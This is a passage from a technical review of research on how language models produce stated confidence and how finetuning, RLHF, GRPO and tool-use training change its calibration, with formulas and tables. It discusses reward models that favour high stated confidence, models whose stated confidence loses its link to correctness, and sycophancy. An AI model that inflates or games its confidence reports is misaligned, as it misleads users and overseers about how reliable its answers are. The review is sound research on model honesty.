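To trace how information flows through the prompt, they used a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and blocked attention between chosen positions. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break at layers 30 to 36 changed it in about 21% of cases, and stopping the line break from attending to the answer at layers 22 to 28 changed it in about 20%. Information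 therefore flows from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

Blocking the connection left most digits unchanged, however, so the experiment is better evidence that this route exists than that it carries most of the information. With a longer prompt, blocking it had no effect, possibly because the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage and retrieval as the main pathway but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect because tokens throughout the chain of thought also carried confidence information.

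The stored state contains more than token probability. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Intervening at the position that produces the first token of the answer did not affect confidence, so the model seems to evaluate the answer separately from generating it. Probes could predict correctness even at positions where steering had no effect, so some of the information they detect is not used in the confidence report.

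### What finetuning changes

Kumaran and colleagues studied models without any confidence finetuning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama 8B model before and after reinforcement learning with a calibration reward algebraically identical to the RLCR reward. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the overconfidence gap from 0.523 to 0.045, while accuracy barely changed (0.345 to 0.358).

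They examined the model with a logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into token predictions as if that layer were the last. In the original model, the late layers favoured high confidence numbers for right and wrong answers alike. After training, those layers shifted the confidence toward low numbers for many wrong answers. The model's output probabilities changed most at the confidence digit and very little at the "Confidence:" label or in the reasoning.

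Guo and colleagues also compared the two models' hidden states using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. CKA stayed close to its maximum of 1 at every layer, and they conclude that training sharpened a confidence structure the model already had. However, CKA summarises the whole arrangement, so it could miss a change in a few directions that matter for confidence. A second model, which they trained to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning, diverged in the late layers.

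Training changed the two models' weights by similar amounts and in similar places, mainly in the attention value and output matrices and the MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately), but it reorganised the late-layer hidden states of only one model. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the hidden states, and this probably applies to later training too.

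Patching gave less consistent results. Replacing the hidden state at the confidence digit had almost no effect in Guo and colleagues' model, and replacing states at random points in the reasoning had more. But in Cacioli's probe-targeted finetuning, patching at the confidence token did change the report. The chain of thought may explain the difference, since it gives the model many places from which to recover the same information, as in Magistral. Guo and colleagues treat their result as suggestive because they changed only one token's state at a time.

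Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked how many of the weight changes matter. Their method adds random noise to a model's weights many times, scores each variant and moves the weights toward the better ones. The score rewards a model for answering correctly and for saying, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. They measured success with

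d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model says it knows the answer, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions for which it says so. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A value of 0 means that the model's "yes" carries no information about whether its answer is correct.

Training raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. When Park and colleagues applied only the largest 10% of the weight changes to the original model, d′ rose to 0.75, so these changes produced about three-quarters of the full gain. They suggest that a specialised subnetwork may be responsible. But 10% of this model is around 150 million weights, and one would expect the largest changes to matter most anyway. The result also doesn't show that these weights are close together in the model.

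The same paper has evidence that the readout is general. The researchers first finetuned the model on invented facts, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. On the invented facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the self-assessment training never covered them. The model learned the facts before the self-assessment training, so the experiment doesn't test whether the readout survives later training.

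If reports draw on a shared internal signal, training one kind of self-assessment should improve another. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* found this in Llama-3.1-8B. Finetuning the model to choose between answering and delegating a question, using only those two labels, also improved its stated confidence. In the model's hidden states, the directions for stated confidence aligned with those for certainty about the answer. Intervening on the stated-confidence directions changed the reports while mostly preserving accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that training on comparisons between two questions did not similarly improve confidence ratings for single questions, so the shared signal doesn't support every format equally.

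*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) identified directions related to uncertainty about the answer that also carried over to stated confidence and delegation. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had a weaker and more selective effect, which suggests that the model has other ways to reach the same decision. A trained link with similar redundancy would be harder for later training to erase.

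### Why stated confidence departs from accuracy

A model without confidence training also has a readout, and it tends to produce numbers that are too high. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for its parts in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2. They measured the preference for high numbers just before the model writes its confidence:

S = mean logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

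A logit is the raw score for a token before the model converts scores into probabilities. To find the source of the inflation, the researchers took questions that the model had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and recomputed S. They used the cases where S fell sharply, which means the model's scores had favored higher confidence for its own wrong answer than for the right one.

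They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference. The top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of S. The important components were mainly MLP blocks and attention heads (parallel units of the attention mechanism) in the middle and late layers, and they acted at the last token before the number. At least eight of the top ten components were the same across question sets.

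Steering these components reduced Qwen's ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111. Replacing their activity with an average reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. These figures don't by themselves show better discrimination, because a model that always wrote 0.2 and got 20% of its answers right would score about as well as Llama.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence to a readout failure, similar to Cacioli's routing problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered each question correctly over 50 attempts. A second probe predicted stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probe directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

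Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles, so this result indicates a missing connection rather than a conflict. The probes also used different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence. Groups of ten directions gave a similar result, with average angles close to those between random groups.

Miao and Ungar did find opposition in another setting. When the prompt asked only for a confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it asked for both a confidence and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". But the joint prompt asks for the confidence first, and they recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the written reasoning can't have caused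 the change, though the request to solve the problem may have.

Their remedy supports the readout account more directly. For each question, they used the accuracy probe to set a target and steered the model's stated confidence toward it. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The hidden states already contained the information needed for better confidence estimates, and linking it to the stated confidence from outside the model was enough to make use of it.

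### Commitment or correctness?

A number can follow an internal signal closely and still say little about correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence, then separately showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or abstain. The main measure was

decision–truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

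Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for token probabilities.

A gap of this kind could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate falls below a threshold, the estimate will predict the decision well, even though the estimates for right and wrong answers overlap. Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without reasoning and removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When the part that stated confidence could account for was instead removed from token probabilities, the remainder predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.69.

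This argument depends on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence about correctness, which they did reasonably well in those four models. In reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. The test is therefore weaker there, although the decision–truth gap was just as large.

The hidden states showed the same split. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer, before the model had seen any prompt about abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would later abstain. A probe for correctness reached 0.66, and the two directions were almost exactly at right angles. Part of the gap in AUROC is unsurprising, because the decision to abstain comes entirely from the model's own computation, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence, with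 the part shared with token probability removed, changed how often the model abstained, which is separate causal evidence.

These results also qualify the earlier finding that the stored state contains more than token probability. Kumaran and colleagues took the extra information as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer, but some of it may instead reflect how likely the model is to stand by the answer.

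Suppose two answers each have a 60% chance of being right, but the model would give one to a user and withhold the other. The model would report the same confidence for both if training had linked its reports to correctness, but different confidence if training had linked them to the decision to answer. In the second case, later training that made the model more willing to answer could raise its stated confidence without changing what it knows. A correctness probe would still work and the numbers would look inflated, so the link would seem broken even though the reports still followed the same signal. Researchers would need a second probe, for the decision to answer, to tell this case from a broken link.

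Kumaran's models had no special confidence training, and training on correctness could in principle shift the report toward the right signal. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, suggest that it does so only in part. They finetuned ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, with a linear layer producing the confidence instead of words. They compared this confidence with accuracy and with output consistency:

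consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option, even a wrong one.

When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on other medical topics, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test topics were much closer to the training topics, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions similar to the training data. On other questions, their confidence was high for mistakes they made consistently, much like the repeated errors that Xi and colleagues' finetuned model failed to detect.

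Consistency and commitment are different measures, but a confidence report tied to either can be high for a wrong answer the model has settled on. A trained link may therefore depend on different signals in different subjects. A test that uses only familiar questions could miss a change on unfamiliar ones.

### Could later training overwrite only the readout?

In several of these results, information about correctness appears earlier in the network than the step that turns it into a number. Gemma collects confidence information at the line break about six to eight layers before retrieving it at the colon. Guo and colleagues saw the effect of training in the late layers, and Zhao and colleagues found most of the inflation circuit in the middle and late layers. Probes in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) were usually best calibrated between layers 16 and 24 and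 often got worse toward the end of the network.

Later training could therefore overwrite a narrow readout while leaving the signal behind it intact. This is an inference, because none of these studies taught a model to report its confidence and then trained it further on something else. Miao and Ungar provide the nearest evidence. They took confidence directions from base models and used them to steer the instruction-tuned versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering moved mean stated confidence from 88% down to 39% or up to 99%. The direction that controls stated confidence had survived instruction tuning in a usable form, but no one had trained the link between that direction and the stated number.

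The readout may also be broader than the inference assumes. Confidence information can reach the reported number by several routes, especially after a long chain of thought. Removing one set of uncertainty directions from Llama-3.3-70B had only limited effects. Later training would have to disrupt enough of these routes to break the link.

Researchers testing whether the link survives later training could check the inference by then restoring the late layers to the weights they had before it. If the later training had damaged only the readout, this should restore much of the link.

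## What do RLHF and reinforcement learning on correct answers do to stated confidence?

Reinforcement learning samples responses from a model, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Its effect on stated confidence depends largely on whether changing only the confidence words can change the score. In RLHF it can, because the reward model scores the whole response, including a line such as "Confidence: 9". In reinforcement learning on correct answers (RLVR), an automatic check of the final answer determines the reward, so "Confidence: 9" and "Confidence: 2" get the same reward if the answer is the same. RLHF can therefore push the stated number up directly, while RLVR can change it only as a side effect. Most of the evidence comes from models that had not been trained to report their confidence, so it only suggests what these methods would do to trained self-reports.

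### Early evidence from token probabilities

The first signs that RLHF harms calibration came from token probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In a quick extra experiment, they tested versions trained with RLHF to be more helpful and harmless, which looked badly miscalibrated. They weren't surprised, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

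A single correction repaired most of the damage. A language model's logits can be divided by a number called the temperature, T, before they become probabilities. If z is the difference between the logits of two answer options, the probability of the higher one is

p = σ(z / T)

With z = 5, this gives 0.99 at the usual temperature of 1 and 0.88 at 2.5. Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5 on three sets of questions, and it largely fixed the calibration on all three. RLHF had mostly pushed the probabilities too far toward 0 and 1. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that good calibration can survive some kinds of finetuning, but warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change can't fix.

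OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared calibration before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The GPT-4 comparison also used the probabilities of answer tokens, so it doesn't show how much confidence the model would have stated if asked.

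*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six post-trained open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their pretrained versions on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities rose from 0.06 before post-training to 0.19 after it, and to 0.22 when the prompts also used the chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the model's. Accuracy rose by nearly five points in total.

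When they asked for a percentage instead, the average ECE rose from 0.39 in the pretrained models to 0.61 in the post-trained models with the chat format. They asked about each question's four options in turn, and three are wrong, so a model that always wrote 100% would have an ECE of 0.75, not far above the post-trained models' average. Post-training here includes supervised finetuning as well as any reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much RLHF contributed. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), chain-of-thought reasoning also endangers the calibration that models have after pretraining.

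The temperature correction doesn't work on the confidence a model states in its text. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that even with the temperature raised as far as possible, models still produced phrases that strengthen a claim more often than phrases that weaken it. The failure is even clearer when a model writes "10" after every answer, because its scores then have no spread to widen or narrow.

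### When the reward depends on the confidence words

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced part of the overconfidence to the reward model. They first compared two models before and after preference training. One was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and the other with DPO. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the models gave a range of scores before this training and mostly scores at the top of the scale after it.

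They then tested reward models on RewardBench, a dataset that pairs a better ("chosen") response to each prompt with a worse ("rejected") one. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score and attached a random score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. In one condition, the two responses were identical except for this score. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the response was a rejected one, for which low confidence would be more appropriate.

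In another condition, the rejected response had the high score and the chosen response had the low one. The reward models then ranked the rejected response first far more often than they did without scores. Every reward model that Leng and colleagues tested had this bias, though its strength varied. The bias weakened but did not disappear when the researchers removed the instruction and left only the scores.

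The pattern is slightly different for confidence expressed in phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to strengthened ones and −1.86 to hedged ones. The reward model penalised hedging heavily but did not favour emphasis over a plain statement. A model that has to state its confidence as a number can't make a plain statement, so any penalty on doubt pushes the number upward.

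RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits this push. If β is the strength of the penalty, π₀ the starting model and r(c) the reward for writing confidence c after a given answer, the best possible policy has a standard form:

π(c) ∝ π₀(c) · exp(r(c) / β)

Suppose a model states its confidence as either 6 or 9 out of 10. Training has linked its confidence to correctness, so it writes 9 after 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Then suppose the reward rises by β for each point of confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Under the formula, this reward multiplies the odds of writing 9 rather than 6 by e³, or about 20. The model now writes 9 after 99% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones, and its AUROC falls to 0.58.

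The odds of writing 9 are still 16 times as high after a right answer as after a wrong one. The probabilities of the confidence tokens therefore still depend on whether the answer is right, but the written number shows little of this. Real reward models won't be this uniform, but the example shows that a constant bias toward high numbers can ruin a report without damaging the signal behind it or the model's ability to use that signal.

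Leng and colleagues also ran training experiments that separate the reward model's bias from the other effects of RLHF. The first run trained Llama3-8B with ordinary PPO on 20,480 prompts, with no added request for a confidence score. In the second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored responses that included one. The third made the same requests but used a corrected reward model, finetuned to favour high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. These are the averages over their six question sets when the model answered without a chain of thought.

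| Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.515 | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| PPO, confidence not requested | 0.541 | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO, confidence requested | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| PPO, confidence requested, corrected reward model | 0.544 | 0.375 | 0.556 |

Ordinary PPO changed little. ECE fell on four of the six question sets, helped by the rise in accuracy, although Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as making calibration worse. But when the responses included a confidence score for the reward model to evaluate, AUROC dropped almost to chance. On school mathematics and object counting, ECE equaled the error rate and AUROC was exactly 0.5, as they would be if the model always stated a confidence of 10. Correcting the reward model while keeping the same prompts reversed the drop, which is good evidence that the reward model caused it.

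The effect was much weaker in Mistral-7B, whose AUROC went from 0.550 before RLHF to 0.540 after ordinary PPO and 0.536 when the prompts included a request for confidence. Its training used a fifth of the learning rate and a penalty five times as strong, which may be why. The corrected reward model brought its ECE down to 0.327 but lowered its AUROC to 0.516, so it reduced the stated confidence without making it more informative. A DPO version of Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.553, almost the same as that of the model it started from.

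All of these models began with an AUROC of about 0.55, so they had very little discrimination to lose. Cacioli's probe-targeted finetuning and similar methods produce AUROCs of around 0.8, so a biased reward model could have a much larger effect on models trained with these methods.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six post-trained models a four-option question with one option given as the answer, then asked how likely that answer was to be right. The same answer appeared in the user's message in one version and in the model's own earlier message in the other.

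All six models gave higher confidence to answers that appeared in their own message. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they stated confidence as a percentage, and 27 points when they used phrases from "very low" to "very high", which were converted to numbers. When the models were asked whether the answer was correct, the probability of the word "true" was 16 points higher on average. For stated percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points in Qwen3 30B. ECE was also 0.18 worse on average when the answer appeared in the model's own message.

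The researchers had placed these answers in the model's message, including wrong options that the model might never have chosen. The extra confidence therefore comes from the answer's position and doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also associates RLHF with sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. The extra confidence here is a different effect, because the model was less confident in answers that appeared in the user's message. The result might be different if the user had argued for an answer.

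The experiment can't show whether RLHF causes this effect, because it compares two ways of presenting an answer, not models with and without RLHF. RLHF may contribute, since it rewards a model for responses it gives in the role of an assistant. Researchers testing whether self-reports survive later training could see a shift of 18 points or more just from asking for confidence in a different format afterwards, and mistake it for a sign that the self-reports hadn't survived. The same effect offers an easy partial remedy, which is to show the model its answer as if the user had supplied it and then ask for its confidence.

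### When the reward depends only on the answer

RLVR commonly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, gives each one a reward rᵢ and computes its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight responses are right and a right answer earns 1, each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) points out that the entire response is trained on one reward. If a response ends with a stated confidence, the tokens that state it get the same advantage as the reasoning, even though they had no effect on the reward.

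One might expect this to reinforce high confidence, because right answers often come with high numbers. On average it doesn't. Let x be the question, y all the text up to the end of the answer and c the confidence that the model π writes after it. Once y is fixed, the advantage A doesn't depend on c, so the average update from the confidence tokens is

E[A · ∇log π(c | x, y)] = E_y[A · Σ_c π(c | x, y) · ∇log π(c | x, y)]

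= E_y[A · ∇Σ_c π(c | x, y)]

= E_y[A · ∇1] = 0

The second line uses the fact that a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The probabilities of all possible confidences add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. A right answer reinforces whichever confidence the model writes after it. Common confidences are reinforced more often but less strongly each time, and the effects cancel.

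This derivation assumes that the number comes after the answer and that updates are on-policy and without clipping, meaning that the model trains on responses it has just sampled and the algorithm doesn't cap the size of the changes. *Confidence Before Answering* studies models that state their confidence first. For these models, the cancellation fails because the answer can depend on the number. If a model is slightly more likely to answer correctly after writing "90%" than after writing "40%", a reward for correctness alone will reinforce "90%". The same applies when a reasoning model states its confidence in the middle of its chain of thought.

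A zero average also means that RLVR doesn't correct the stated number if other effects of training move it away from the internal signal, because the model loses no reward when this happens.

Updates that improve a model's answers are likely to change its stated confidence in several ways, because the weights that produce the confidence also help produce the reasoning and the answer. The derivation covers only the gradient from the confidence tokens, so it puts no limit on this side effect.

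Sampling noise is another cause of saturation, where the model almost always states the same number. The noise cancels out over many samples, but each update uses only a few, so the probabilities of the different numbers drift randomly. They move most while several numbers are plausible and hardly at all once one is almost certain. In their work on CalibSFT, Wang and colleagues prove that a concentrated confidence distribution suppresses the policy gradient. A model can therefore drift into saturation more easily than out of it, even if the reward doesn't depend on the stated number.

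Clipping can push this drift in a consistent direction. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) analyses how GRPO makes models more confident in the text they generate. GRPO stops raising or lowering a token's probability once that change reaches a set proportion, and the paper finds that the overall effect favours higher probabilities. Because every token in a response shares the same advantage, a successful response also reinforces tokens that had nothing to do with its success, including stylistic ones. For a confidence report, this would favour the numbers the model already writes most often, which are high ones in a model that hasn't been trained to report its confidence.

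The last cause is that RLVR concentrates probability on fewer answers. If earlier training linked stated confidence to token probability or to agreement among samples, and RLVR raises both, stated confidence should rise too. It would then track that measure as faithfully as before but be less well calibrated.

### What GRPO did to Qwen3-8B

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its thinking mode turned off. Their main measure of overconfidence is positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. They report that PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 after training, and average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

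Ma and colleagues found the rise in PCE using confidence computed from the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. They also measured stated confidence, by prompting the model to give a number between 0 and 1 after its answer, and the results were different. The table shows averages over five sets of competition and other mathematics problems.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
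|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The ECE and PCE of stated confidence improved because accuracy rose by 11 points. But AUROC fell on all five sets and ended close to chance, so stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

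By the paper's formula, PCE is a part of ECE and can't be larger, but the reported PCE for token probability after GRPO is 0.362, while the ECE is 0.248. The published PCE values probably average over the overconfident bins alone. If so, the model became more overconfident where it was already overconfident, but its confidence was closer to its accuracy overall. ECE also fell on all five sets for Qwen3-14B and on four of five for Llama 3.1 8B. The claim that RLVR worsens calibration therefore depends heavily on the metric.

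Ma and colleagues ran GRPO on the original problems, which didn't ask for a confidence, so noise and clipping had no confidence tokens to act on. The fall in AUROC must have come through the shared weights or through changes in the reasoning and answers. Part of the fall could also reflect a different mix of errors. If GRPO mainly fixed mistakes that the model had already rated low, the remaining mistakes would be harder to tell from right answers. Token probability kept most of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, so the responses still contained information about correctness that the stated confidence didn't convey.

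Qwen3-8B had no confidence training before GRPO, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.609. The experiment shows that a weak, untrained link between stated confidence and correctness can weaken further without any reward or penalty on confidence. It doesn't show whether a stronger, trained link would weaken as much.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that RLVR inherently causes overconfidence. Their first theoretical result is that, without a term that encourages variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof supports a weaker claim, that the objective allows this collapse but doesn't require it, because any distribution over correct responses earns the maximum reward.

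Their second result is a conflict between gradients. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence that goes with the response. They assume that mean confidence is above accuracy and that right responses tend to have higher confidence, so Cov(R, φ) > 0. Training for accuracy makes right responses more common, which raises mean confidence, but an overconfident model needs lower confidence to be calibrated. If ℓ is the calibration loss and c the mean confidence, the inner product of the two directions of improvement is

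−(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(R, φ) < 0

A negative inner product means that a step toward one goal is a step away from the other. But the proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although training for accuracy raises it. If the loss is the squared gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and both are free to move, the inner product becomes

2 · (mean confidence − accuracy) · (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

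This can't be negative for an overconfident model. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so Cov(R, φ) is never larger than Var(R). Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones. At 50% accuracy, its mean confidence is 0.90, which is 0.40 above its accuracy. At 60% accuracy, its mean confidence is 0.91 and the gap is 0.31. Higher accuracy has improved the model's calibration, as it improved the ECE of Qwen3-8B. Both calculations hold the confidence of each response fixed, so neither accounts for how token probabilities sharpen during training.

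The experimental evidence for a trade-off between calibration and accuracy is also mixed. RLCR, which rewards both, reached 32.8% accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 40.0% for GRPO when both stated a confidence. Over all five sets the difference was much smaller, 56.5% against 57.4%. GRPO scored 60.4% on those five sets when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence, so asking for one lowered its accuracy by three points.

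The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), gives separate rewards to separate parts of the response. The reasoning and answer get the usual reward for correctness. The confidence c gets

−|c − target|, with target = ½ · (accuracy of the group) + ½ · (1 if this response is right, 0 if not)

A mask applies each advantage only to its own tokens. This removes the correctness advantage from the confidence tokens, where, by the derivation above, it had no effect on average but added noise. Both advantages still update the same weights. Over the five mathematics sets, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation.

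The confidence reward is flawed in principle because absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, the model minimizes its average error by always stating 0.8, even though its accuracy is 0.6. In the experiments, this mixed target still gave a lower ECE than the 0.209 from group accuracy alone.

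Ma and colleagues also find that DCPO spreads confidence more evenly over the scale than GRPO or RLCR on mathematics. On code, however, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that confidence stated after GRPO, RLCR or DCPO clustered on a few values that right and wrong answers shared. A separate reward may therefore improve average calibration without producing reports that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

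### When confidence is measured

Whether RLVR helps or harms confidence also depends on where in the response researchers measure it. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first learned by supervised finetuning on correct solutions from a larger model, and the second by GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the token probabilities that a teacher, here the same larger model, assigns to them.

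None of these models stated a confidence. Li and colleagues used a measure of how strongly the model concentrates its probability on one next token:

confidence = −(1/k) · Σ log p(v), over the k most likely tokens v

The confidence value is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other candidates then have very low probabilities. Confidence measured before the reasoning began was tested on whether it predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote over many attempts. Confidence measured after the reasoning was tested on whether a vote among the 10% most confident attempts was more accurate than a vote among all of them. The figures are averages over four sets of problems.

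| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised finetuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

GRPO had the worst confidence before reasoning and the best after it. Its AUROC before reasoning was 0.320, well below chance, so the model tended to start with higher confidence on problems it would fail. Reversing the ranking would give 0.680, so the confidence still carried information, but it would have misled anyone who took it at face value. As the model settled on a line of reasoning, its confidence came to differ clearly between right and wrong attempts.

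Distillation showed the opposite pattern. The distilled model's confidence was informative early on, but later in the reasoning it was higher for wrong attempts than for right ones. With supervised finetuning, the difference in confidence between right and wrong attempts stayed fairly steady for most of the response, so this model's confidence was the most useful for stopping poor attempts early. On the 2024 AIME problems, cutting off low-confidence attempts until only 30% of the tokens remained raised the finetuned model's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%.

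These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model tested only on mathematics, and a trained report may not depend on this kind of token probability. Still, they suggest that the position of the report matters. A model that states its confidence after answering could draw on the part of the response where GRPO left the signal strongest. A model that had learned to state its confidence before reasoning might still follow its signal closely after GRPO, yet rank problems in the wrong order.

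### Starting from a trained link

Leng and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all applied later training to models that had not been trained to report their confidence. The CalibSFT experiments by Wang and colleagues do start from a model with confidence training, but all five of their reinforcement learning methods also train confidence. The experiments therefore don't show whether trained self-reports survive reinforcement learning that doesn't train confidence.

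A direct test of RLVR could train two copies of a calibrated model with a reward for correctness alone, asking for a confidence after each answer in only one of the runs. If stated confidence got worse only in that run, the likely cause would be noise or clipping at the confidence tokens, and masking those tokens might prevent it. If it got worse in both runs, the cause would be changes to the shared weights or to the answers, and masking would not help. The Qwen3-8B results make the second outcome more likely, since the model's stated confidence lost most of its ranking ability in a run that never asked for it.

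## What do tool-use training, distillation and new-domain finetuning do to stated confidence?

Rewarding only correct answers does not reward a model for changing its stated confidence. Other kinds of later training are more likely to affect it. A model trained to use tools reads their output before stating its confidence. A distilled model may copy its teacher's confidence along with the teacher's reasoning. Finetuning on a new domain changes the model's answers and their token probabilities. Most of the evidence here also comes from models that had not previously been trained to report confidence.

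### Search results and code output

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, distinguish two kinds of tool. Evidence tools, such as web search, return information of uncertain quality. Verification tools, such as a code interpreter, run what the model writes and return a deterministic result.

Their pilot study used one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three settings. The model answered without tools, then with a prompt that let it call a tool, and finally after reinforcement learning on tool use. It had search for two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, and a Python interpreter for three sets of mathematics problems. The main measure was mean confidence on incorrect predictions:

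MCIP = (1 / |W|) · Σ cᵢ, over the questions i in W

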